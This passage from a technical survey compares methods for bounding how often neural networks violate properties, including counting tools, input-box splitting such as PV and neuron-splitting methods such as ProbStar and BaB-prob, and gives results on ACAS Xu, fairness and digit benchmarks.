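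A multiplicative error rules that out, since an estimate within a factor of 1.8 can be 0 only if the true value is 0. Such an estimate therefore also answers the yes-or-no question, at least for inputs from a finite set. For this reason, Baluta, Shen and colleagues note that no fast randomized method can guarantee a small multiplicative error unless NP = RP, meaning that fast randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP. But Larry Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomized algorithm can achieve any fixed multiplicative error with a modest number of calls to an NP solver. In theory, then, a perfect yes-or-no verifier would provide most of what is needed to estimate even very rare failures. This is the strongest theoretical objection to the hardness view, because most of the gap between NP and #P disappears when an approximate answer is good enough.

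The volume of a single polytope is easier still to estimate. Around 1990, Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan found a fast randomized algorithm that does so to within any chosen percentage, without an NP solver. The one-neuron network is therefore hard only if the exact value is required.

Random sampling cannot produce sound bounds, because those must hold with certainty. Most complexity theorists expect that every fast randomized algorithm has a fast deterministic counterpart. If they are right, some fast method could compute any network's violation probability to within 0.01 with certainty. But nobody knows of one, and the available methods for sound bounds can take exponential time. The theorems do not show that rough sound bounds must be hard to compute, so the scarcity of such bounds needs another explanation.

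Worst-case results can also mislead about how hard a problem is in practice. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* shows that yes-or-no verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, yet α,β-CROWN can prove properties of networks as large as VGGNet-16. The networks and properties that people verify are evidently much easier than the worst case. The hardness theorems alone can't explain why counting hasn't benefited as much from this, so the hardness view needs a further explanation.

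### Approximate counting with a logic solver

The closest practical version of Stockmeyer's idea is NPAQ, a tool Baluta and colleagues built for binarized networks in 2019, a year before the sampling tool PROVERO. Each neuron in these networks outputs the result of a vote among its inputs. One neuron in their worked example outputs 1 exactly when at least two of its three input bits are 1. NPAQ translates all the neurons and the property into one logic formula whose solutions correspond to the inputs to be counted.

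The translation needs helper variables, which can inflate the count. The condition "x1 and x3 are both 1" has one solution, but its encoding leaves a helper variable free to be 0 or 1, so a solver would count two. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the input bits.

An existing program, ApproxMC3, then estimates the count by adding random parity constraints. Each constraint requires a randomly chosen group of input bits to contain an even number of ones, or in other cases an odd number. About half of the solutions meet each constraint, regardless of how they are arranged. Once only a few remain, a SAT solver, which finds solutions to logic formulas, can list them. If a million inputs break the property, 14 constraints leave about 61 of them, and the program multiplies 61 by 2^14 to get an estimate of roughly a million. It repeats this with new constraints to reduce the risk of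 a poor estimate.

The guarantee has two parameters, ε for the error and δ for the chance of missing it:

true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count, with probability at least 1 − δ

Baluta and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each estimate had at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Stricter settings took much longer to run. For a fairness question about gender on one small network, reducing ε to 0.1 raised the running time from 16 minutes to more than three hours, and reducing δ to 0.01 as well raised it to over 15 hours. The estimates barely changed, which suggests that those from the default settings were more accurate than guaranteed.

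NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. The formulas came from 84 networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters, trained on census records or on handwritten digits shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels. Some formulas covered 2^96 possible inputs, too many to check individually. The running time depended little on how common the solutions were, whereas random testing gets slower as failures get rarer.

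However, the robustness experiments made little use of this advantage. They covered changes to at most five of the 100 pixels, and on average between 10% and 39% of the changed images were misclassified. A few hundred random images would be enough to estimate such high rates to within a factor of 1.8. There are only about 75 million ways to change exactly five pixels, so a modern graphics card could run a network this small on all of them in minutes. Yet 26 of NPAQ's 31 timeouts were on these robustness questions. The experiments show that approximate counting works on small binarized networks, but they include few cases where it was the best available method.

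### Counting failures in ordinary networks

NPAQ's results do not carry over to ordinary networks, because converting a network to binarized form generally changes which inputs violate the property. Marzari and colleagues count violations in the original network instead, using a yes-or-no verifier. Their exact counter first checks whether any input in a given box violates the property, then whether any satisfies it. If only one kind exists, the whole box is safe or unsafe. Otherwise the counter halves the box and repeats both checks on each half.

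This works with any complete verifier but must call it a great many times. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the exact counter took three to four hours. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

NPAQ's shortcut is hard to reproduce here. A parity constraint on the binary digits of the inputs would scatter the remaining points across the whole input region, while bound propagation works best on small, compact boxes. Marzari and colleagues therefore wrote a second tool, CountingProVe, which halves the set of violations with ordinary cuts:

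1. Sample violations in the current box and cut one input's range at their median, so that each side holds about half of them.
2. Keep one side at random and discard the other.
3. After s cuts, use an exact counter on the small box that remains.
4. Multiply the number of violations found there by 2^s, then divide by 2^β as a safety margin.

Each violation survives all s random choices with probability 2^−s. The estimate is therefore correct on average before the safety margin is applied, even if the tool places its cuts badly. With the margin, the chance that the estimate exceeds the true value is at most 2^−β, by Markov's inequality. CountingProVe repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest result, which is too high only if every run was too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance that the final result is too high is at most 2^−7, or 0.8%.

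This yields only a lower bound. Neighboring violations tend to survive or disappear together, so a single run can give an estimate far below the true value. Parity constraints separate neighbors, which allows guaranteed lower and upper bounds. To get an upper bound, CountingProVe applies the same procedure to the safe inputs. Marzari and colleagues report 99% confidence in the resulting interval, but their argument supports about 98.4%, because either bound could be wrong.

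On a two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, CountingProVe returned an interval of 54.13% to 57.5% after 34 minutes. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden neurons, requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. On this property, CountingProVe took an average of four hours per network and returned intervals averaging 2.83 percentage points wide. For one of the networks, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%.

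These intervals took four hours to compute, but they are statistical bounds, and roughly 1,000 random inputs would give a range of similar width and confidence in well under a second. CountingProVe used 3 million samples just to place its cuts. It also does badly when there are no failures. For ACAS Xu network 3.3, it bounded the violation rate between 0% and 2.54% after 245 minutes, while α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that there were no violations.

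Better engineering has since helped the exact method more than one might expect from the theory. For the 2026 thesis, Marzari gave an exact counter tighter linear bounds and ran it on many boxes in parallel on a consumer graphics card. It measured violation rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.2% on three ACAS Xu networks in 4.5 to 12.5 hours, where the older counter had not finished in 24. It also handled a robot navigation network with 13 inputs in less than six hours. These results are exact only up to a chosen resolution, since the tool eventually stops splitting boxes. The problem is still #P-hard, and the improvement came entirely from techniques that yes-or-no tools already used.

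### Counting failures in quantized networks

Quantized networks round every number to a few bits so that they can run on small devices. They have a finite number of possible inputs, so an exact count is meaningful without further assumptions. Downing, Eiers and colleagues built a counter for these networks, called VerQ2, in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. In their tests, every number had eight bits, four of them after the binary point, so an input between −1 and 1 could take 33 values.

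VerQ2 goes through the network one neuron at a time. Each hidden neuron can output zero, the largest number the format allows, or something in between, and a solver called Z3 rules out the cases that no input can produce. For each combination that remains, VerQ2 uses Z3 to find a misclassified input, excludes that input and searches again until none are left. This last step takes longer when there are more failures.

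Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests on 16 small networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. VerQ2 found the exact number of failures in 119 tests, taking about a minute on average, compared with an estimated 22 hours or more to try every input. But only five of those tests had any failures. In the other 114 the number was zero, which a yes-or-no verifier for quantized networks could also have established.

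In the other 41 tests, VerQ2 ran out of time and reported only the failures it had found so far. These give a sound lower bound on the violation probability, but a safety argument needs an upper bound, which VerQ2 could not supply.

VerQ2's best results are for very rare failures. In one region of 2,951,578,112 inputs, it found that a network with 30 hidden neurons misclassified exactly 374, or about one in 7.9 million. Random testing would need around 7.9 million runs on average to find one, and several times as many to estimate the rate reasonably well. Counting can therefore give guaranteed answers about rare failures that are hard to find by sampling, but so far only on networks far smaller than those that yes-or-no tools can handle.

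## Certain bounds from cutting the inputs into boxes

A sound upper bound on the violation probability is enough for most safety arguments. Yes-or-no tools that use input splitting already prove individual boxes safe, so to compute such a bound they would only have to add up the probabilities of those boxes and subtract the total from one. On this view, probability bounds lag mainly because few people have extended the existing tools.

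PV, the tool by Boetius and colleagues, is the clearest test of this idea. It works well for networks with a few inputs but hardly at all for images.

### How PV computes its bounds

PV keeps a list of undecided boxes and two numbers, L and U, that enclose the probability that the property holds. At the start, the list contains a single box, the whole input region, with L = 0 and U = 1. PV then repeats these steps:

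1. Pick the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output on that box.
3. File the box as safe if the bounds show that every input in it satisfies the property, as violating if they show that every input breaks it, and as undecided otherwise.
4. Add the probability of a safe box to L, or subtract the probability of a violating box from U.
5. Cut an undecided box in two and return both halves to the list.

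In practice, PV picks a batch of boxes at a time and processes them in parallel. The method is mostly ordinary input splitting, but PV also adds up probabilities and continues after finding a violation.

PV cuts the inputs into boxes because the probability of a box is easy to compute. If the inputs are independent, it is a product with one factor per input:

P(box) = P(a1 ≤ x1 ≤ b1) · … · P(ad ≤ xd ≤ bd)

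For correlated Gaussian inputs, PV adds a linear layer in front of the network that turns independent Gaussian variables into correlated ones, then cuts the independent variables into boxes. It can also handle Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on a few others, and mixtures of simple distributions. If an input has no upper limit, PV cuts it at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the remaining unbounded box becomes less and less probable.

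The choice of which input to cut matters a great deal. PV tries a cut along each input, uses interval arithmetic to estimate quickly how much the output bounds would improve, and makes the most promising cut. The obvious alternative is to halve the longest side of the box. Boetius and colleagues found that PV solved all 18 problems in a fairness set with its own rule, but only eight when it always cut the longest side.

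Fairness rules such as demographic parity involve several probabilities, so PV bounds each one separately and combines the results. Suppose half of all applicants are disadvantaged and the required ratio of acceptance rates is 0.8. If between 20% and 24% of all applicants are both disadvantaged and accepted, and between 24% and 26% are both advantaged and accepted, the ratio lies between 0.77 and 1, which is too wide a range to show whether the rule holds. If further cuts narrow these ranges to 21.5–22.5% and 24.5–25.5%, the ratio is at least 0.84 and PV can return "satisfied".

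### The two-input example in boxes

The network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) violates the property f = 0 wherever x1 + x2 > 1.5, which happens with probability 0.125 under uniform inputs. Each round below halves both sides of every undecided box, which takes PV two levels of cuts.

The first round produces the same four quarters as before. Only the top right one is undecided, so the violation probability is at most 0.25.

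The second round cuts that quarter into four boxes with sides of 0.25:

- Where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 0.75, their sum is at most 1.5, so the box is safe.
- Where both lie between 0.75 and 1, their sum is at least 1.5. It equals 1.5 only at one corner, and a single point has probability zero, so the box counts as violating.
- In the other two boxes the sum ranges from 1.25 to 1.75, so they stay undecided.

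The violating box has an area of 0.0625, which becomes the lower bound on the violation probability. The two undecided boxes could add at most 0.125 to that. In the third round, each undecided box splits in the same way into one safe, one violating and two undecided boxes.

| Round | Undecided boxes | Bounds on the violation probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0625 to 0.1875 | 0.125 |
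| 3 | 4 | 0.09375 to 0.15625 | 0.0625 |

Each round halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided boxes, all of which lie along the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 1.5. The number of rounds PV needs depends on the bound to be proved. It can prove that the violation probability is below 0.3 after one round and below 0.2 after two. Proving that it is below 0.126 takes eight rounds and leaves 128 undecided boxes.

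### Why the bounds are certain

CROWN's output bounds are valid, so every box classified as safe or violating is classified correctly. The boxes don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The true probability therefore lies between L and U.

This is true after every step, so a user can stop PV at any time and still have valid bounds. However, PV does not account for rounding errors when it computes and adds probabilities. Boetius and colleagues say it could be extended to do so.

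PV is complete, meaning that it is certain to reach an answer eventually, if some further conditions hold. The true value must not lie exactly on the threshold, and inputs exactly on the boundary between good and bad must have a total probability of zero. The output bounds must become exact as boxes shrink, as they do with both interval arithmetic and CROWN. PV must also eventually get to every box that has positive probability and cut along every input dimension.

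PV's preferred cutting rule does not guarantee the last of these, because it could keep cutting the same input forever. The guarantee is restored if PV regularly cuts the box's longest side instead. In tests where it did this on every tenth cut, PV still solved all 18 fairness problems and was only slightly slower.

### How the cost grows with the number of inputs

An eventual answer can take a very long time. Take uniform inputs in a cube with d dimensions and cut the cube into boxes with sides of length h. The boundary between good and bad inputs is a surface with d − 1 dimensions, so it passes through roughly (1/h)^(d−1) boxes. Each of these has a probability of h^d, so together they leave a gap of about h. A gap of ε therefore takes on the order of

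(1/ε)^(d−1)

undecided boxes. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 100 boxes with two inputs, 100 million with five and 10^16 with nine. The real numbers can be much lower or higher, since they depend on how large the boundary is and how it lies relative to the sides of the boxes.

Published results for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, fit this rule fairly well. Boetius and colleagues bounded the probability that three of the networks violate Property 2, and recorded the bounds after one minute and after one hour. By the rule, running 60 times as long should narrow the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8. The gaps narrowed by factors of 2.7, 2.6 and 7.4. The network with the largest improvement violates the property on only 0.15% of inputs, so most of its undecided boxes after one minute were probably far from any boundary and undecided only because CROWN's bounds were still loose.

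A yes-or-no query can often avoid covering the boundary with small boxes, either because one counterexample answers it or because the property holds by a clear margin and no boundary lies inside the region. But whenever the violation probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the region contains a boundary, and a tool must cover the whole boundary with small boxes to get tight bounds. This explains the lag more concretely than the #P-hardness theorems do, because it applies to approximate sound bounds as well as to exact counts. However, the limit is specific to boxes, and other ways of cutting the inputs might avoid it.

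The limit is severe for image classifiers. Wang and Tsiotras tested PV on ten networks that read handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Depending on the network, it solved between none and 40% of the problems and reached the 120-second time limit on the rest. These timeouts account for almost all of the average running time, so PV must have solved the problems it did solve in a fraction of a second, presumably because CROWN could settle the entire region before any useful splitting took place.

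### What PV achieved on small problems

When a network has few inputs, PV is much faster than earlier tools. FairSquare, from 2017, also divides the inputs into boxes and adds up their probabilities, but it finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. This is slower than bound propagation.

FairSquare's own benchmark consists of the 18 fairness problems mentioned above. Its three networks have only one or two hidden neurons and use two or three facts about a person to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. Within the 15-minute limit, PV solved all 18 problems and FairSquare solved 14. On those 14, PV took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657.

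PV can also slow down sharply when only the input distribution changes. The benchmark's distributions allow impossible values such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues removed these values, most problems became easier, but one that had taken 56 seconds was still unsolved after 15 minutes. They think the network has a complicated boundary in a region that became more probable. A problem's difficulty therefore depends on both the network and how much probability lies near its boundary.

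SpaceScanner, from 2020, divides the inputs into polytopes instead of boxes. It uses concolic execution, which means running the network on a concrete input, recording the conditions met along the way (such as which neurons were active), and treating all inputs that meet the same conditions as one piece. Measuring how often small disturbances change the advice of one ACAS Xu network took a reported average of 33 minutes per problem.

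PV took an average of 21 seconds, and at most 209, on 125 problems of the same kind. It stopped once its bounds were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. It ran on a four-core processor from 2013, while SpaceScanner had 46 threads on a newer server. The comparison isn't exact, because SpaceScanner's code is not public and Boetius and colleagues had to choose their own starting inputs. More importantly, only two of the network's five inputs varied in these problems. With d = 2, a gap of 0.001 takes on the order of a thousand boxes, so this was an ideal case for PV.

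All five inputs vary in the Property 2 experiments. The table compares PV's bounds with the exact rates from ProVe_SLR, the parallel counter from Marzari's thesis. ProVe_SLR took hours per network.

| ACAS Xu network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

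PV's advantage is that it quickly gives bounds that may already be good enough. If the violation probability must be below 3%, ten seconds are enough for network 4.3.

In other cases, the bounds stayed loose. Network 3.3 has no violations of Property 2, yet PV's upper bound was still 0.84% after a minute. On two harder ACAS Xu properties, the bounds on the violation probability after an hour were still 0% and 30% for one and 0% and 15% for the other.

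Random sampling was often faster, too. ε-ProVe, a tool that computes upper bounds with 99.9% confidence from samples, found tighter bounds than PV did in one minute on 20 of the 36 networks to which Property 2 applies. On 13 of the other 16, PV reached a tighter bound in less time, and its bounds were certain.

To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues created a benchmark called MiniACSIncome from US census data. It has eight instances, which use between one and eight facts about a person, such as sex, education and weekly working hours. The task in each is to determine whether a network with ten hidden neurons satisfies demographic parity under a model of the population. PV took between 16 seconds and 22 minutes to solve each of the first seven, and found all seven networks unfair. It did not solve the eighth within the one-hour time limit.

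All the variables in this benchmark are discrete, so the number of possible inputs is finite. It grows from 2 in the smallest instance to 31 million in the seventh and 2.4 billion in the eighth. PV's running time grew much more slowly, only doubling when a seventh variable multiplied the number of inputs by 18. Once there were too many inputs to evaluate in a single batch, PV was also faster than a simple program that tried them all. But a ten-neuron network takes so little computation that a modern graphics card could probably evaluate all 2.4 billion inputs in minutes. So, as with NPAQ's robustness tests, the benchmark doesn't show that the more sophisticated method is needed at this size.

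More encouragingly, PV's running time on the instance with four variables barely changed as the network grew from ten hidden neurons to 10,000. This suggests that running time depends much more on the number of inputs and the complexity of the boundary than on the number of neurons. Size may still matter in other cases, because the larger networks were no more accurate and so had probably learned boundaries about as simple as those of the small ones.

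### Cuts that follow the boundary

If the boundary determines how much computation is needed, it makes sense to consider the boundary when placing the cuts. Suppose a network breaks a property whenever x1 > 0.7. Halving cuts x1 at 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and always leaves an undecided strip around 0.7. A cut at 0.7 would settle the problem immediately.

The probabilistic-hull method by Li and colleagues uses random samples to look for such cuts. It starts with the most probable undecided box, as PV does, and runs the network on points drawn from that box. If some points are safe and others are not, the method draws more points and tends to keep those whose outputs are close to breaking the property. It then fits a regression tree to them. This is a standard machine-learning technique that repeatedly splits data at a threshold on one variable, so that the points in each part have similar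 values. Each final part of the tree is a smaller box, which CROWN checks in the usual way. (A "probabilistic hull" is a box aligned with the input's Gaussian distribution, so that its probability is easy to compute.)

The samples affect only where the cuts go. CROWN must prove that a box is safe or violating before the box counts toward the bounds, so unrepresentative samples waste time but don't make the final bounds unsound.

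On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the method produced upper and lower bounds that were 0.015 to 0.076 apart, taking 47 to 386 seconds per network on a graphics card. ProbStar, which cuts along the network's neurons, left a wider gap on all nine. The narrowest gap is slightly weaker evidence than the others, because Li and colleagues chose the method's settings by trying 250 combinations on that network.

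They also tested a controller that lands a simulated rocket and has nine inputs. The bounds were 0.08 apart in the easiest of its four test cases, about 0.25 apart in two others, and 0.65 apart in the hardest. We can learn very little about whether the controller is safe from bounds that are 0.65 apart. The hardest case took only 34 seconds on the graphics card, because the method stops once no undecided box has a probability above 0.001, however many such boxes remain. There must have been at least 650 of them in this case, since their probabilities add up to the 0.65 gap.

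A longer run would have narrowed the interval, but probably not by much. With nine inputs, the rule above implies that halving the gap takes 256 (2^8) times as many boxes. At that rate, the 34-second run would take 2.4 hours to reach a gap of 0.33 and almost a month to reach 0.16. The rule is only a rough guide when the gap is this wide, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, their method still suffers as the number of dimensions grows.

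Better cuts can still save a lot of work. When Li and colleagues replaced their boundary-following cuts with cuts along the longest side, the average gap rose from about 0.03 to 0.065 on ACAS Xu and from 0.25 to 0.92 on the rocket controller. With the simpler cuts, the bounds for the rocket were almost uninformative when the method stopped.

### Why reports about ACAS Xu disagree

Li and colleagues also ran a basic form of PV on the nine ACAS Xu networks, and it reached the two-hour time limit on every one. Plain input splitting can still work with five inputs, however. Wang and Tsiotras found that PV settled 92% of the competition's ACAS Xu instances within 120 seconds each. The average was 15 seconds including timeouts, so the solved instances must have averaged less than seven seconds.

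The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Boetius and colleagues | Wang and Tsiotras | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Uniform | Gaussian | Gaussian |
| Tool | PV | PV | Basic version that halves the longest side |
| Stopping rule | Fixed time, up to 1 hour | Bounds settle whether the probability is at least 0.95 | No undecided box above 0.00001 |
| Hardware | Four-core processor from 2013 | Graphics card | Graphics card |
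| Result | Gap of 0.005 to 0.052 after 1 minute | 92% settled within 2 minutes | No network finished in 2 hours |

The stopping rule probably explains much of the disagreement. If a property holds with probability 0.99, PV can settle whether the probability reaches 0.95 while almost 4% of the probability is still undecided. The rule that Li and colleagues used requires a tool to keep cutting until every undecided box is tiny, even if the bounds were tight enough to be useful much earlier. On network 2.2, their own method finished with a gap of 0.0675, so it must have left at least 6,750 undecided boxes.

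The basic version also lacks PV's rule for choosing cuts, which raised the number of problems solved on FairSquare's benchmark from eight to 18. The shape of the input distribution is a less likely explanation, since Wang and Tsiotras used Gaussian inputs too. They scaled the noise so that 99.7% of it fell within an ellipsoid matching the original input ranges.

Even together, these differences do not fully explain the timeouts. When Li and colleagues made their own method cut along the longest side, it finished ACAS Xu in an average of 279 seconds. The basic version also cuts along the longest side, so something else in its implementation must have slowed it down. One possible cause is that it makes one cut at a time, while a regression tree can divide a box into as many as 32 pieces at once.

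The results for Property 2 also suggest that input splitting can handle five inputs. Eight of the nine networks appear in both papers, and on all eight, PV's bounds were closer together after one minute on an old processor than the hull method's were after 81 to 386 seconds on a graphics card. Two-hour timeouts can clearly be avoided, but this doesn't prove that PV is better, because the distributions differ and the hull method used its own stopping rule.

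A run that times out can still have produced bounds. In a further test, Li and colleagues used copies of the ACAS Xu networks with tanh, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU. This time they recorded the basic version's bounds when it stopped or after 30 minutes, whichever came first. It finished before the limit on two of the nine networks. Its upper and lower bounds were 0.016 to 0.23 apart, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for the hull method.

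## Certain bounds from cutting along the network's neurons

PV needs so many boxes because the boundary between good and bad inputs usually runs at an angle to their sides. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and can bend only where a neuron switches between active and inactive. A tool that cuts the input space at those switches gets polytopes whose sides can follow the boundary, so it may need far fewer regions.

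In the two-input example, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5), a single cut where the neuron switches separates the good inputs from the bad ones. The bad inputs form a triangle whose area, 0.125, is the exact violation probability. Bounds computed from boxes can only approach this value.

However, the tool has to compute the area, or the volume in higher dimensions. This is easy for a triangle, but the polytopes for even a small image of a handwritten digit have 784 dimensions.

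### PROVEN: one pair of linear bounds

The oldest method of this family avoids the difficulty by making no cuts at all. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the margin g(x), which is the score of the correct label minus the score of some other label. CROWN encloses the margin between two linear functions:

A·x + d ≤ g(x) ≤ B·x + e

Wherever the lower function is positive, the margin is positive too. For a random input X, this gives

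P(A·X + d > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(B·X + e > 0)

Each of the two outer probabilities involves a single weighted sum of the inputs. If X is Gaussian, so is the sum, and a standard formula gives the probability from its mean and variance, however many inputs there are. Weng and colleagues also derive formulas for independent noise with a limited range. Worst-case analysis already produces the two linear functions, so the probability bounds take almost no extra computation.

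They can also be much more favorable than a worst-case bound. Suppose the lower function has a weight of 0.1 on each of 784 pixels and equals 0.3 at the original image. An adversary who can change every pixel by 0.01 can lower the function by 0.784, so worst-case analysis proves nothing. If each pixel instead changes by an independent random amount between −0.01 and 0.01, the changes mostly cancel. The standard deviation of their combined effect is about 0.016, so a drop of 0.3 is practically impossible.

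In their experiments, Weng and colleagues required the label to stay the same under the noise with probability at least 99.99%. The noise level they could certify was up to 78.9% higher than CROWN's worst-case level on small networks, and up to 32.8% higher on large ones. They call the 99.99% a confidence level, but it is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and the method uses no sampling.

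PROVEN has no way to tighten loose bounds. In the two-input example, CROWN's upper line is (x1 + x2)/4, which is positive everywhere except at the corner (0, 0). The lower line can be x1 + x2 − 1.5, which is positive exactly on the violating triangle. PROVEN can therefore show only that the violation probability lies between 0.125 and 1.

### ProbStar: carrying a Gaussian through the layers

ProbStar, introduced in 2023, makes every cut that the network's neurons require. *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems* (Tran, 2025) defines a ProbStar by a center c, a matrix V, a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d, and a Gaussian distribution for the variables α. The ProbStar represents the points c + Vα for all α that meet the constraints, and its probability is P(Cα ≤ d).

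A tool passes this set through the network as follows:

1. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, replace c with Wc + b and V with WV. The constraints stay the same.
2. At a ReLU whose input could have either sign, make two copies of the set. Add the constraint "active" to one copy. Add "inactive" to the other and set that neuron's value to zero.
3. After the last layer, add the constraints that describe a violation, and sum the probabilities of the sets that remain.

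The variables α never change, so each final set corresponds to a polytope of original inputs, and these polytopes don't overlap. The cuts also involve no approximation, so the total would be exact if the tool could compute each polytope's probability exactly.

However, each undecided neuron can double the number of sets. *StarV*, a paper by Tran, Choi and colleagues about the tool that implements ProbStar, reports results for Property 2 on ACAS Xu network 1-6. The run on this 300-neuron network produced 376,352 final sets, 80,621 of which contained violations, and took 1,287 seconds on 16 processor cores. nnenum, a yes-or-no tool that uses similar sets, found its first counterexample in 1.6 seconds.

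StarV can save time by dropping any intermediate set with a probability below a chosen limit. The dropped sets count as safe in the lower bound on the violation probability and as violating in the upper bound. With a limit of 0.00001, only 4,874 sets remained and the run took 228 seconds. But the upper bound rose from about 0.0009% to 5.4%, evidently because the small probabilities of many dropped sets added up.

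Boxes can do better than this when there are few inputs. Li and colleagues also ran ProbStar on the rocket controller, where its bounds were 0.36 to 0.83 apart. In all four test cases, the gap was wider than with their own box-based method. ProbStar also took longer, but it could run only on the processor, so the running times are a less informative comparison than the gaps.

### Polytopes that are sure to satisfy the property

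Preimage approximation works backwards from a property of the output to its preimage, the set of all inputs that satisfy the property. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) look for polytopes that lie entirely inside this set.

The first polytope comes from the same kind of linear bound that PROVEN uses. Suppose a classifier must score label 1 above labels 2, 3 and 4. Linear bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on each of the three margins, and the inputs for which all three bounds are positive form a polytope. Every input in the polytope is certain to get label 1, so the polytope's share of the region's volume is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds under a uniform distribution.

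If this share is too small, the tool splits the region along an input or a neuron and finds a new polytope in each part. It picks the neuron that divides the region most evenly. It also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds so that as many sample points as possible fall inside the polytope. Poor samples would only make the polytope smaller than it could be, because the linear bounds are valid for any slope the tool may choose.

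The approximation takes much less computation than finding the whole preimage. For a set of small aircraft-collision networks with 21 hidden neurons, an exact method needed an average of 131 polytopes and 6,363 seconds. Zhang and colleagues covered about 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds.

They also tried neuron splitting on a network for handwritten digits with six layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could change by up to 0.07, they covered an estimated 75% of the good inputs with 247 polytopes in about two minutes. At 0.08 they needed 522. At 0.09, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5% of the good inputs after more than eight minutes.

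In one case with changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds, while two polytopes covered an estimated 100% of the good inputs after three seconds. This doesn't settle the yes-or-no question, because the 100% is estimated from random samples and a small uncovered region could still contain violations. But it is more useful than no answer to a user who only needs to know that violations are uncommon.

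### How BaB-prob works

Like PROVEN, BaB-prob uses linear bounds, and it splits neurons only as needed. Each branch consists of a list of decisions, such as "neuron 7 is active and neuron 12 is inactive", and lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input fits these decisions and satisfies the property.

Wang and Tsiotras start with a single branch and no decisions, which amounts to running PROVEN. BaB-prob then repeats these steps:

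1. Add up the lower bounds of all branches, and separately the upper bounds.
2. Stop if these totals settle whether the property holds with the required probability η.
3. Otherwise, take the branch with the widest gap and choose a neuron in it that could still be active or inactive.
4. Replace the branch with two new ones, one for each case, and recompute the linear bounds and probabilities.

Computing a branch's probability is more complicated than in PROVEN. Decisions about neurons in deeper layers are not linear conditions on the input, so BaB-prob replaces them with linear bounds too. The branch's lower bound includes only inputs for which the linear bounds guarantee every decision and the property. The upper bound includes all inputs for which the linear bounds do not rule out any decision or the property. Each bound is the probability that X lies in a polytope with one side for each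 decision and one for the property.

Replacing the decisions in this way can leave some probability unaccounted for, whereas the two halves of a split box always add up to the whole box. Let x1 be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose that the linear bounds place a neuron's preactivation between x1 − 0.3 and x1 − 0.1. Its sign is then uncertain for every x1 between 0.1 and 0.3. If every input satisfies the property and BaB-prob splits on this neuron, the active branch gets lower and upper bounds of 0.7 and 0.9, and the inactive branch gets 0.1 and 0.3. Adding the lower bounds guarantees only that the property holds with probability at least 0.8, although it always holds.

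Wang and Tsiotras call the probability that a neuron's sign is uncertain in this sense its uncertainty level, which is 0.2 in the example. It is quick to estimate because it involves only two linear conditions. They use it in two rules for choosing neurons:

- The ordered rule splits all undecided neurons in the first layer before moving on to the second, and so on. A neuron's preactivation is exactly linear once all earlier layers are settled, so the uncertainty level is always zero.
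- The scored rule ranks neurons by how much a split should improve the output bound, using a formula from yes-or-no verification. It then takes the highest-ranked neuron with an uncertainty level of at most 0.01.

The ordered rule can waste many splits on neurons that hardly affect the output. This matters most in convolutional networks, where one layer can have tens of thousands of neurons. The scored rule needed up to 100 times fewer splits on these networks, but the ordered rule generally needed fewer on fully connected ones. A low uncertainty level does not guarantee a good split, as Wang and Tsiotras acknowledge, because it limits only one source of the gap.

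The proof of soundness relies on how BaB-prob computes the two probabilities. The lower polytope lies inside the true set of inputs for a branch, the upper polytope contains that set, and the branches together account for every input. Completeness follows because the number of neurons is finite. Once a branch has no undecided neurons, the network is linear on it and the two bounds coincide. BaB-prob would therefore finish even when the true probability equals η exactly, whereas PV can run forever in that case. But n undecided neurons can produce up to 2^n branches, so the guarantee of finishing has little practical value for a large network.

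### Where neuron splits beat boxes

Wang and Tsiotras tested both rules against PROVEN and PV. Every test used Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per instance. For each image network, they used 30 correctly classified images and compared the correct label with one randomly chosen wrong label, whereas a full robustness test would compare it with all nine.

The table shows the share of instances that each method settled.

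| Problems | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, six layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
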